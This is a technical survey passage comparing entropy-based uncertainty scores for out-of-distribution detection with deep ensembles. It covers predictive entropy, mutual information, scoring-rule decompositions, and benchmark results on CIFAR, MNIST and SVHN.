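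## Predictive entropy and mutual information from several models

If one network splits its probability evenly between "cat" and "dog" for both a blurred photograph and a house number, any score based on its softmax probabilities is the same for both images. Several networks can distinguish the images if they all split their probability evenly for the blurred photograph but confidently predict different classes for the house number.

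### Splitting the entropy in two

Suppose M models give an image the class probabilities p₁, …, p_M, where each pₘ is a list with one entry per class, and let q be the average of these lists. Writing H for Shannon entropy, the quantities of interest are:

- predictive entropy, H(q);
- expected entropy, the average of H(p₁), …, H(p_M);
- mutual information, which is predictive entropy minus expected entropy.

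The table gives their values in nats for two models and two classes.

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.95, 0.05) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.533 | 0.436 | 0.097 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first two images have the same average prediction, so their predictive entropy is the same, 0.69. Mutual information is 0 for the first image, where the models agree, and 0.64 for the second, where they predict different classes. The two scores can also rank images in a different order. The first image has higher predictive entropy than the third but lower mutual information. If the fourth image is a house number, neither score identifies it as OOD, because both models confidently make the same prediction.

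Mutual information also equals the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the models' predictions from their mean, where KL(p‖q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ).

1. Predictive entropy is −Σ qₖ log qₖ. Since qₖ is the average of the models' probabilities pₘₖ, this equals the average over models of −Σ pₘₖ log qₖ.
2. Replace −log qₖ with −log pₘₖ + log(pₘₖ/qₖ). For each model, the first part sums to H(pₘ) and the second to KL(pₘ‖q).
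3. Predictive entropy is therefore expected entropy plus the average of KL(pₘ‖q), and that average must be the mutual information.

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Mutual information is therefore zero exactly when all the models make the same prediction. In the second row of the table, each model's divergence from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.99 log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.5) = 0.637.

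Mutual information is a term from information theory. If one of the models is picked at random and a label is drawn from its prediction, mutual information measures how much the label reveals, on average, about which model was picked. According to *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022), Houlsby and colleagues proposed the decomposition in 2011 for active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people should label next. Researchers now commonly read predictive entropy as total uncertainty, expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard for OOD detection too.

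### Estimates from a few models

In theory, the averages run over every model in the posterior, but deep ensembles usually have only five to ten members.

The number of models limits the mutual information. Because q is an average of M lists with no negative entries, qₖ is at least pₘₖ/M for every model. The ratio pₘₖ/qₖ is therefore at most M, so each model's divergence from the mean is at most ln M. This limit is 0 for one network, 0.69 for two and 1.61 for five. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) add that mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes either.

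Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, argue that this ceiling makes disagreement a poor measure of how unfamiliar an input is, since different degrees of unfamiliarity may produce similar values. They also note that every member can be confidently wrong in the same way. An ensemble's disagreement reflects only the hypotheses its members represent, and the right one may be missing.

Small ensembles also underestimate mutual information on average, although their estimate of expected entropy is unbiased. Suppose half of all plausible networks are certain that an image shows a truck, and the other half are certain that it shows a ship. The true mutual information is 0.69. Two networks drawn at random agree half the time, which gives an estimate of 0, and disagree half the time, which gives 0.69, so the average estimate is 0.35. The average rises to 0.58 with five networks and 0.64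 with ten. Christensen and colleagues show that the shortfall always equals the average KL divergence of the small ensemble's mean prediction from the mean over all networks.

Lowering every image's score by the same amount would not change the AUROC, but random variation between images is more harmful. With two networks, half of the images in this example would get a score of zero, the same as a frog that every network recognises.

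Christensen and colleagues reduce the bias with a jackknife correction. They recompute the mutual information with each of the M models left out in turn, then subtract (M − 1) times the average of these values from M times the full estimate. This doesn't require running the networks again. With two models, leaving one out always gives a mutual information of zero, so the correction doubles every score. Doubling makes the average estimate in the example exactly right but leaves the AUROC unchanged. With three or more models, the correction can change the order of the images.

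Very confident networks cause a different problem. If each of five networks puts all its probability on one of ten classes, mutual information depends only on how their votes split. It can take only seven values, so many images will tie. The lowest is 0 for a unanimous vote, the next is 0.50 for four against one, and the highest is 1.61 for five different classes. Real networks are rarely this extreme, but a similar constraint applies when they come close. If four networks give (1, 0) and the fifth gives (0.9, 0.1), the expected entropy is 0.065 and the mutual information is only 0.033. For two classes, Christensen and colleagues prove that no other set of five predictions with the same predictive entropy has a higher mutual information, and they conjecture a similar limit for more classes.

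Christensen and colleagues use this result to help explain why mutual information tends to shrink as networks get larger, a pattern known as epistemic collapse. Larger networks are usually more confident, which pushes their predictions into the constrained region. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, mutual information's share of predictive entropy fell to about 20% for the largest networks and rose when more networks were added to the ensemble. They do not regard greater confidence as the only cause, and also cite Andreas Kirsch's suggestion that a large network works partly like an ensemble internally, so that much of the disagreement averages out before it reaches the output.

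The disagreement also measures different things depending on how the models differ. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) split it into a part due to the choice of training data and a part due to randomness in the training procedure. The members of a standard deep ensemble all train on the same data, so only the second part can appear. Five networks may therefore agree about an image even if networks trained on another sample of photographs would disagree with them.

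### Measures built from other losses

Shannon entropy is only one way to measure uncertainty. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, and Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, start instead from a loss, the penalty for predicting certain probabilities when the label turns out to be y. The loss must be proper, meaning that nobody can lower their expected penalty by reporting probabilities other than the ones they believe. Such a loss gives three measures:

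1. Treat each model's prediction in turn as the true class probabilities. The total uncertainty is the average expected loss from predicting q.
2. The aleatoric part is the average expected loss that would remain if one knew the true probabilities and predicted those.
3. The epistemic part is the difference, which is the loss one would expect to save by learning which model is right.

Log loss, −log p_y, gives the entropy measures. Brier loss is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Zero-one loss is 0 if the most probable class is correct and 1 otherwise. In the table, k* is the class with the highest average probability.

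| Loss | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | H(q) | average of H(pₘ) | average of KL(pₘ‖q) |
| Brier | 1 − Σ qₖ² | average of 1 − Σ pₘₖ² | average of Σ (pₘₖ − qₖ)² |
| Zero-one | 1 − max qₖ | average of 1 − max pₘₖ | average of max pₘₖ − pₘₖ* |

Under Brier loss, epistemic uncertainty is the variance of each class's probability across the models, summed over classes. Under zero-one loss, total uncertainty is one minus the softmax confidence of the averaged prediction, so softmax confidence and predictive entropy both correspond to total uncertainty, under different losses. Alamri and colleagues show that the entropy and variance decompositions follow from one general law, which splits the spread of the labels into spread between the models and spread within each model's prediction.

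The next table splits the total for three images into its aleatoric and epistemic parts, in that order.

| Predictions of the two models | Log loss | Brier loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 + 0 | 0.500 + 0 | 0.500 + 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.056 + 0.637 | 0.020 + 0.480 | 0.010 + 0.490 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) | 0.374 + 0.188 | 0.260 + 0.115 | 0.250 + 0 |

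In the last row, one model gives the most probable class a probability near 1 and the other gives it a probability near 0.5, yet the epistemic part under zero-one loss is zero. It is zero whenever all the models have the same most probable class, even if they give that class or the others very different probabilities. This suits some purposes because, as Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024) point out in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, a learner may need to know only which decision is best, and that decision is not in doubt if every plausible model has the same most probable class.

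For OOD detection, zero-one disagreement produces many ties. Suppose all members of an ensemble have the same top class for 90% of ID images and 60% of OOD images. All of these images score zero, so 54% of the ID-OOD pairs are ties. In another 36%, the OOD image has a positive score and the ID image has zero, which is the right order. Both scores are positive in 4% of pairs. Even if all of those were in the right order, the AUROC could not exceed 0.67, with each tie counted as half. Total uncertainty under zero-one loss does not have this problem, because it still varies when the models agree on the class.

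Hofman and colleagues argue that the loss should match the task, and that no measure is best for every task. Their argument applies most clearly when a system may decline to answer and its users know how serious each mistake is. An OOD detector has no such obvious loss on class predictions, since none of the classes is right for an image of a house number. Kotelevskii and Panov acknowledge a related limit of their derivation, which assumes that every input has true class probabilities. These are hard to define for a photograph of a pigeon shown to a classifier of cats and dogs.

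### Which model predicts, and what stands in for the truth

Even with log loss, there is more than one way to measure disagreement. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) start from the cross-entropy −Σ pₖ log tₖ, where p is the predicting model's probabilities and t is the true ones. This is the average surprise, under t, of labels drawn from p. It equals H(p) + KL(p‖t), and they interpret the first term as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic.

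The truth t is unknown, so we must replace it with a single given model, the average of the ensemble, or a member drawn at random. The prediction can come from any of the same three, which gives nine measures. The table shows their epistemic parts, with r for a single reference model.

| Predicting model | Truth: model r | Truth: the average q | Truth: each member in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model p | KL(p‖r) | KL(p‖q) | average of KL(p‖pⱼ) |
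| The average q | KL(q‖r) | 0 | average of KL(q‖pⱼ) |
| A random member | average of KL(pᵢ‖r) | average of KL(pᵢ‖q) | average of KL(pᵢ‖pⱼ) |

The aleatoric part depends only on the row. It is H(p) in the first row, H(q) in the second and expected entropy in the third. The middle entry of the bottom row is mutual information, which gives predictive entropy when added to expected entropy. The entry above it has the same total, but there all of it counts as aleatoric. Whether predictive entropy measures aleatoric or total uncertainty therefore depends on which model we treat as making the prediction, but the score and its AUROC are the same either way.

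The bottom right entry, the expected pairwise divergence, is the main alternative to mutual information. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023), an earlier paper by the same group, proposed it because the average prediction may not approach the truth. If half of the plausible models predict "truck" with certainty and half predict "ship" with certainty, the average gives even odds, which none of those models predicts. The expected pairwise divergence compares the models with one another, so it doesn't treat that average as the truth.

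The pairwise divergence is never smaller than the mutual information. To see why, write it as −(average H(pᵢ)) − (average of Σ qₖ log pⱼₖ), then add and subtract H(q):

average KL(pᵢ‖pⱼ) = average KL(pᵢ‖q) + average KL(q‖pⱼ).

The first term on the right is the mutual information, and the second is the same comparison in reverse. For the predictions (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), the two terms are 0.64 and 1.61, so the pairwise divergence is 2.25. That divergence is an average that includes each model's comparison with itself, which contributes zero.

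Unlike mutual information, the pairwise divergence has no ceiling. Moving the two predictions to (0.9999, 0.0001) and (0.0001, 0.9999) raises mutual information only from 0.64 to 0.69, but it doubles the pairwise divergence to 4.60. This avoids saturation but makes the score depend heavily on tiny probabilities, which training does little to make accurate. If one model gives a class zero probability and another does not, the divergence is infinite. Schweighofer and colleagues note that only the measures that treat the average prediction as the truth are guaranteed to be finite.

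### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics of the entropy decomposition but doubt that its parts measure what their names suggest. They list properties that a measure of uncertainty should have and find that the entropy measures lack several. Their main examples have two classes, and the learner's belief is a distribution over the probability t of the first class.

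One learner has no information and gives equal weight to every probability t from 0 to 1. Another has information that t is either 0 or 1 but not which, so it gives each a weight of one half. Predictive entropy is 0.69 for both. Mutual information is 0.19 for the first learner and 0.69, the highest possible value, for the second. Wimmer and colleagues argue that the second learner should have the lower value because it has more information. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

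This is a fair description, but it is not clearly a defect. Mutual information measures how much one label would reveal, and a single label would tell the second learner everything and the first learner very little. The requirement that the uniform belief have the highest epistemic uncertainty also conflicts with another property on the list, that epistemic uncertainty should rise when a belief spreads out without changing its mean. The first learner's belief turns into the second's if each t moves to 1 with probability t and to 0 otherwise, which leaves the mean at one half. A measure that always rises with spread must therefore rank the second learner higher. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) reports that no measure satisfies all five properties it takes from the list.

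Mutual information rises when a belief spreads out around a fixed mean. Entropy is concave, so the spread lowers expected entropy but leaves predictive entropy unchanged, and mutual information is the difference between the two. Hofman and colleagues use the same argument for every loss in their family. Toure and Stephens repeat a mistaken claim by Wimmer and colleagues that mutual information also fails this property. The example Wimmer and colleagues give changes the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, so it does not test the property.

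One objection to mutual information is that it changes when a belief moves without changing shape, whereas epistemic uncertainty should stay the same. It does change. Mutual information is 0.027 nats for a uniform belief from 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.030 for one from 0.45 to 0.85. The effect is larger near the ends of the scale. Two models that give a class probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05 have a mutual information of 0.0075 nats, nine times as much as two that give 0.48 and 0.52, although both pairs are 0.04 apart. The difference may be reasonable, since 0.05 is five times 0.01.

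Alamri and colleagues reply that such properties follow from the choice of loss. They prove that disagreement is unaffected by shifts only if the loss has a quadratic form, as Brier loss does. Someone who wants that property can use variances instead of entropies. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), co-authored by Wimmer, proposes such measures for each class separately. But variance also fails the requirement about the uniform belief, since the variance of t is 0.08 for the learner who knows nothing and 0.25 for the one who knows that the answer is certain.

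The criticism of expected entropy is harder to answer. Noise in the data should not depend on how much a model has learned, but expected entropy does. When Wimmer and colleagues trained on increasing shares of MNIST and CIFAR-10, expected entropy started high and fell in three of four experiments, although the images were no less ambiguous. Schweighofer and colleagues agree that expected entropy is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true noise. They treat aleatoric uncertainty as a property of the predicting model instead of the data. This removes the contradiction, but the term loses much of the meaning people wanted it to have.

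Wimmer and colleagues also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. At the start of learning, both total and epistemic uncertainty ought to be at their maximum. If they share a scale, the aleatoric part must then be zero for the sum to hold, even when the labels are noisy. This problem matters less for OOD detection, where only the order of the images counts, than for interpreting the parts as amounts of two kinds of uncertainty.

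Another response is to stop weighting the models. In their 2024 paper, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier treat the plausible predictions as a set and define epistemic uncertainty as the largest divergence between any two of them. This avoids representing ignorance by a uniform distribution. But it does not rank the two learners as Wimmer and colleagues wanted, because under Brier loss the largest squared distance is 2 both for the set of all possible predictions and for the set that contains only the two certain ones.

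## Experiments comparing the scores, and why they disagree

Some experiments find that predictive entropy detects OOD inputs better than mutual information, and others find the reverse. Two models and six inputs are enough to produce both results. The table assumes two classes, and its second column gives each model's probability for the first class. The other columns are in nats.

| Input | Model probabilities | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
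|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0 |
| ID | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| ID, ambiguous | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| OOD | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| OOD | 0.95, 0.45 | 0.611 | 0.443 | 0.168 |
| OOD | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |

Predictive entropy ranks 6.5 of the nine ID-OOD pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.72. All of its losses involve the ambiguous ID input, which ties with one OOD input and outscores the other two. Mutual information ranks 7.5 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83. It loses credit only on the OOD input where both models give 0.70, because their agreement makes that input tie with every ID input.

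Without the ambiguous input, predictive entropy ranks all six remaining pairs correctly. Its AUROC rises to 1.00, while mutual information's stays at 0.83, so now predictive entropy does better, even though the models and the OOD inputs are the same.

Suppose a share a of the ID inputs resemble the ambiguous one and the rest resemble the other two. The rule for mixtures then gives predictive entropy an AUROC of 1 − 0.83a and mutual information an AUROC of 0.83 whatever a is, so mutual information has the higher AUROC only if more than a fifth of the ID inputs are ambiguous. Its AUROC also depends on the OOD inputs, and is 1 − b/2 if the models agree on a share b of them.

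Predictive entropy is mutual information plus expected entropy, so the choice between predictive entropy and mutual information depends on whether adding expected entropy helps. In this example, expected entropy has an AUROC of 0.67 without the ambiguous input and 0.44 with it.

### Five networks on CIFAR

Malinin and Gales found in 2018 that predictive entropy outperformed mutual information, according to *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021). Much of the later literature used only predictive entropy or softmax confidence. Of the recent papers that Mukhoti and colleagues list, only two tried the mutual information of a deep ensemble as an OOD score.

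They attribute the 2018 result to benchmark datasets containing few ambiguous images. If the networks are rarely unsure about ID images, high predictive entropy usually means an image is OOD, whichever part of the entropy is high.

They also compared the two scores, using deep ensembles of five networks and averaging over 25 runs. Each table cell gives the AUROC of predictive entropy, then of mutual information, in percent.

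| Network | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 / Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 97.7, 97.2 | 92.1, 91.3 | 90.1, 90.9 | 79.5, 77.0 | 83.0, 82.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.8, 94.1 | 89.9, 89.8 | 88.7, 89.0 | 83.4, 84.2 | 77.7, 81.6 |
| ResNet-110 | 95.1, 94.7 | 90.2, 89.7 | 89.0, 88.4 | 83.7, 85.1 | 81.1, 81.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.8, 95.8 | 90.7, 90.7 | 89.6, 89.3 | 88.3, 88.4 | 81.5, 81.7 |
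| VGG-16 | 92.8, 91.0 | 89.0, 88.4 | 87.7, 88.7 | 79.6, 72.1 | 78.7, 76.3 |

Before rounding, predictive entropy is ahead in 15 of the 25 comparisons and mutual information in 10. The gap is less than one point in 18 of the 25. Predictive entropy has the largest lead, 7.6 points, for VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with SVHN.

The largest lead for mutual information, 3.9 points, comes from ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and it looks like an anomaly. This is the only one of the 25 comparisons in which the ensemble's predictive entropy does not beat the softmax entropy of a single network (77.7% against 79.8% AUROC).

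Using an ensemble often mattered more than the choice between its two scores. For the Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, going from one network's softmax entropy to the ensemble's predictive entropy raised the AUROC on SVHN from 94.4% to 97.7%, while the choice of ensemble score changed it by only half a percentage point.

Mutual information did better than predictive entropy on ImageNet-O. With ensembles of three networks, its AUROC was 55.5% for ResNet-50, 58.0% for a wider ResNet and 56.6% for VGG-16, while predictive entropy stayed between 51% and 52%. But ImageNet-O's images were selected for high softmax confidence, which puts predictive entropy at a disadvantage because images with high confidence tend to have low entropy.

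### Ambiguous digits

To test what happens when ID images are ambiguous, Mukhoti and colleagues built a dataset called Dirty-MNIST. They used a network that compresses each image of a digit into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from that list. They blended the lists for two digits and reconstructed an image from the result, producing a digit that could reasonably be either. They labelled each blended image several times, drawing the labels at random from the predictions of an existing ensemble. Half of Dirty-MNIST is these blended images, and the rest is ordinary MNIST digits.

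The table compares softmax entropy with a score based on feature density for three networks trained on Dirty-MNIST. The OOD set is pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

| Network | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84.2% | 71.4% |
| VGG-16 | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 83.0% | 99.9% |

Pearce and colleagues found an average AUROC of 96.3% for softmax entropy with ordinary MNIST as the ID set and four OOD sets, including Fashion-MNIST. If the clean half of Dirty-MNIST had a similar AUROC, the mixture rule would give about 70% for the ambiguous half. This is a rough estimate because the networks and training data differ.

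The experiment shows that ambiguous ID images can greatly weaken an entropy score. It does not compare predictive entropy with mutual information, since each result comes from a single network. Such a comparison on Dirty-MNIST would also tend to favour mutual information, because Mukhoti and colleagues used an ensemble's mutual information to filter out blended images that looked like junk. Few of the remaining ambiguous images should therefore make an ensemble's members disagree much.

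One active learning experiment compared the two ensemble scores, mutual information and predictive entropy, on ambiguous digits. The unlabelled pool contained 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Picking images by feature density or by the mutual information of three networks worked best. Predictive entropy did worse than feature density, and the gap widened as the training set grew. With only ordinary digits in the pool, an ensemble needed 155 labelled images to reach 90% accuracy with mutual information and 185 with predictive entropy.

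### Feature density

Feature density needs only one network. Like the density score of Pearce and colleagues, it fits a mixture of Gaussians to the network's activations on the training images and flags new images whose activations have a low density under that mixture. The mixture has one Gaussian per class, weighted by that class's share of the training data. Mukhoti and colleagues also train the network with a constraint on its layers called spectral normalisation.

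An ambiguous digit can have a high density because the training data contain other ambiguous digits. A shirt should have a low density even if the network classifies it as a 7 with high confidence.

The method fails if the network maps unfamiliar images to the same activations as familiar ones. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore want distances between activations to stay roughly in proportion to distances between images. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, help keep different images apart. Spectral normalisation limits how far a layer can stretch the distance between them.

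On CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the OOD set, the Wide-ResNet's feature density had an AUROC of 97.9% with spectral normalisation and 96.1% without it. The five-network ensemble reached 97.7% but took five times the compute. VGG-16 has no residual connections, and its feature density reached only 89.6% even with spectral normalisation, while its ensemble reached 92.8%.

### Can one network's entropy be trusted?

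Mukhoti and colleagues also argue that the softmax entropy of a single network is inconsistent on OOD inputs. Networks trained on the same data may give the same OOD image low, high or intermediate entropy. They derive the problem from disagreement within an ensemble:

1. Suppose an OOD image and an ID image have the same predictive entropy, but the OOD image has higher mutual information.
2. Expected entropy is predictive entropy minus mutual information, so the OOD image has lower expected entropy.
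3. Expected entropy is an average over the networks. At least one network must therefore give the OOD image lower entropy than the ID image, which is the wrong order.

In the worked example, the ambiguous ID input and the OOD input with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 have the same predictive entropy. Each model alone gives the OOD input an entropy of 0.056 and the ambiguous input an entropy of 0.693, so both models rank the pair in the wrong order.

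The proof requires the two predictive entropies to be close. Mukhoti and colleagues omit this condition when they restate the result in words, and the claim is false without it. For example, the OOD input with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.45 has higher mutual information than the first ID input, yet both models also give it higher entropy.

Under this condition, the argument concerns pairs that the ensemble's predictive entropy hardly separates either. It does not show how common these pairs are, but they cannot be most of the pairs in the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test, because softmax entropy has an AUROC of 94.4% there for the Wide-ResNet.

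### Sixteen pairs of datasets

Schweighofer and colleagues tested their whole family of measures with ensembles of ten networks. They trained on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet, and used the other three datasets and LSUN as OOD sets, which gives 16 pairs.

An epistemic measure was the best score on only one of the 16 pairs, Tiny ImageNet with SVHN. A measure of total or aleatoric uncertainty was best on the other 15. The family contains eight distinct epistemic measures that are not always zero and eight distinct measures of the other two kinds, so a shortage of epistemic measures does not explain this result.

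Averaged over all pairs, the best scores for ResNet-18 were predictive entropy and the sum of expected entropy and expected pairwise divergence. For DenseNet-169 and RegNet, the best score was expected entropy, which ignores disagreement between the networks. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that these datasets contain little label noise, and that high entropy therefore seldom comes from an ambiguous ID image.

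They repeated the test with two other ways of getting several predictions, both of which take less compute than ensembles. Monte Carlo dropout gave largely the same ranking as the ensembles. The Laplace approximation, applied here only to the last layer, fits a Gaussian around the trained weights and samples from it. With this method, the total and aleatoric measures performed almost identically, and much better than the epistemic ones.

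In the CIFAR-10-C experiment, the task was to tell clean CIFAR-10 test images from versions with added noise, blur and other corruptions at five levels of severity. With deep ensembles, epistemic measures did better than the others at intermediate severities and about equally well at the highest. But with the Laplace approximation, total and aleatoric measures did better at every severity.

Schweighofer and colleagues found that expected entropy can be less helpful for detecting adversarial images, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. They attacked one network and tried to tell the altered images from the originals. Total and aleatoric measures worked best after a simple one-step attack, as they had for OOD images, but epistemic measures worked best after a stronger attack with many steps.

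The stronger attack made its target more confident about the altered images than about the originals, so the target's own entropy was lower on the altered images, when detecting them requires it to be higher. The rest of the ensemble was less affected, and its disagreement with the target could still reveal the attack. The worked example includes a similar case, an input to which one model gives 0.99 and the other 0.01.

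### Comparisons among epistemic measures

Hofman and colleagues conclude that mutual information is the best measure for OOD detection, which seems to contradict the results on 16 pairs. Their main experiment, however, compares only epistemic measures. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and computed the epistemic parts under log loss (mutual information), Brier loss and zero-one loss. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the AUROCs were:

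| Source of the predictions | Log loss | Brier loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.702 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.845 | 0.836 | 0.808 |

The losses ranked in the same order when Places365 and SVHN were the OOD sets. Across all nine comparisons, mutual information scored 0.4 to 1.3 points higher than the Brier measure and 4 to 13 points higher than the zero-one measure.

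These results are compatible with those of Schweighofer and colleagues, because mutual information can be the best epistemic measure and still have a lower AUROC than predictive entropy. On the same two datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, predictive entropy had the higher AUROC for four of the five architectures that Mukhoti and colleagues tried. A table that contains only total or only epistemic uncertainty is therefore little help in choosing between them.

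The zero-one measure performs poorly because it produces many ties. Hofman and colleagues attribute log loss's lead to its heavier penalty for overconfident predictions.

An approximation from Toure and Stephens shows how log loss differs from Brier loss. If the models' predictions are close together, mutual information is roughly

Σ Var(pₖ) / (2μₖ),

where μₖ is the average probability of class k and Var(pₖ) is its variance across the models. The Brier measure is the same sum without the division by 2μₖ. The same variance therefore counts 50 times as much in mutual information when a class has an average probability of 0.01 as when it has 0.5. A confident network gives most classes very small probabilities, and mutual information is more sensitive to disagreement about them. This may be why it has a small lead over the Brier measure.

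Toure and Stephens propose the approximation as a score in its own right, because each term shows how much one class contributes to the disagreement. They report that it had the highest AUROC in their OOD tests on clinical and image data. When they trained a Bayesian network from scratch on data with added label noise, the approximation responded to the noise less than mutual information did. With transfer learning, which starts from a network trained on another task, both measures got much worse.

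The label-noise result matters for the worked example, where every ID input has a mutual information of exactly zero. The predictions of real networks also differ somewhat on ambiguous images, so ambiguity can raise mutual information too.

### Ratios and averages

Some papers support an epistemic measure by showing that its average is higher on OOD images than on ID images. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of evidence for an alternative to a deep ensemble that typically adds about 1% to the size of the network. The method splits each weight matrix of a pre-trained network into a set of directions and their strengths. All members of the ensemble share the directions, and each learns its own strengths.

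They fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. The average mutual information of their four-member ensemble was 3.4 times as high on OOD images as on ID images, compared with 3.2 times for an ordinary deep ensemble.

A higher ratio does not imply a higher AUROC. Suppose a score is 0.1 for every ID image. If it is 0.2 for every OOD image, the ratio is 2 and the AUROC is 1. If it is 3 for a tenth of the OOD images and 0.05 for the rest, the ratio rises to 3.45 but the AUROC falls to 0.1. This happens because a few extreme scores can dominate an average, while the AUROC counts each image equally.

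Turkoglu and colleagues report AUROCs with softmax confidence as the score. These were 76.6% for a single network, 79.2% for the deep ensemble and 81.6% for their own method. The best result, 82.8%, came from an ensemble whose members each add a small set of trained weights to a shared network. These figures don't measure how well mutual information works as a detector, but they show how much AUROC can depend on how the ensemble is built when the score stays the same.

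Aldomà and colleagues looked at individual images instead of averages. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 and 20% SVHN images. The SVHN images were concentrated among those with high predictive entropy, but their mutual information was not systematically higher than that of the CIFAR-10 images. Mutual information also rose with expected entropy, so these two components of predictive entropy did not behave like separate signals.

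This conflicts with the 97.2% AUROC that Mukhoti and colleagues found for mutual information on the same two datasets. In their ensemble, a random SVHN image almost always had higher mutual information than a random CIFAR-10 image. Differences between the networks may explain the conflict. Or, because Aldomà and colleagues sorted the images by bounds on their predictive entropy, they may in effect have compared ID and OOD images of similar entropy. Mutual information could then have a high AUROC by itself but add little to predictive entropy.

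When Aldomà and colleagues increased the share of SVHN images in the test set, the average mutual information at a given level of expected entropy went down. SVHN images must therefore have caused less disagreement among the networks than CIFAR-10 images with the same expected entropy. In that ensemble, SVHN images differed from CIFAR-10 images mainly in the uncertainty of the individual networks, which fits the strong results for expected entropy on the 16 pairs.

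If the share of OOD images rises with predictive entropy, a threshold on entropy catches a larger fraction of the OOD images than of the ID images. This is discrimination, so their interpretation goes too far in attributing the concentration of OOD images at high entropy to prevalence instead. Their practical warning still holds, because many ID images also have high entropy and would cause false alarms.

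### Which explanations hold up

The studies disagree partly because they compared different measures. The claim that mutual information is best comes from a comparison of only epistemic measures. When predictive entropy is included, it usually performs best on standard image benchmarks, though often by a small margin. Aldomà and colleagues cite two more studies in which aleatoric measures did better than epistemic ones: a 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, and an experiment by Kotelevskii and colleagues.

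Ambiguous ID data can reverse the ranking, as the worked example shows, but the evidence that this happens in real OOD tests is indirect. In Mukhoti and colleagues' results, mutual information is ahead in four of 15 comparisons with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and in six of ten with CIFAR-100. Their ensembles classified 95% to 97% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but only 78% to 83% of CIFAR-100 images, so CIFAR-100 probably had more ID images with high entropy. Schweighofer and colleagues found an epistemic measure to be best on only one pair, and its ID set, Tiny ImageNet, also has many classes.

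Other results do not fit the explanation based on ambiguity. Schweighofer and colleagues found that total or aleatoric measures did best on every pair with CIFAR-100 as the ID set. In their active learning experiments, predictive entropy matched mutual information on MNIST and beat it on Fashion-MNIST, whose classes are less clear-cut. If ambiguity were decisive, mutual information should have done better than predictive entropy on Fashion-MNIST.

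Ambiguous ID images also cannot explain why the ranking of the two ensemble scores changes with the OOD set. For the Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, predictive entropy is the better score when the OOD set is SVHN or CIFAR-100, but the worse one when it is Tiny ImageNet. The ID images and the networks are the same in all three tests, so the difference must come from the OOD images. None of these experiments tests the effect of ambiguity directly, which would require keeping the OOD set fixed, varying the share of ambiguous ID images and computing both scores each time.

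The networks matter at least as much. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set and SVHN as the OOD set, mutual information is 7.6 points behind for VGG-16 and 1.4 points ahead for ResNet-110. The data are the same for both networks, so neither ambiguity nor distance can explain the reversal. Toure and Stephens likewise conclude that the quality of the approximate posterior affects the results at least as much as the choice of measure.

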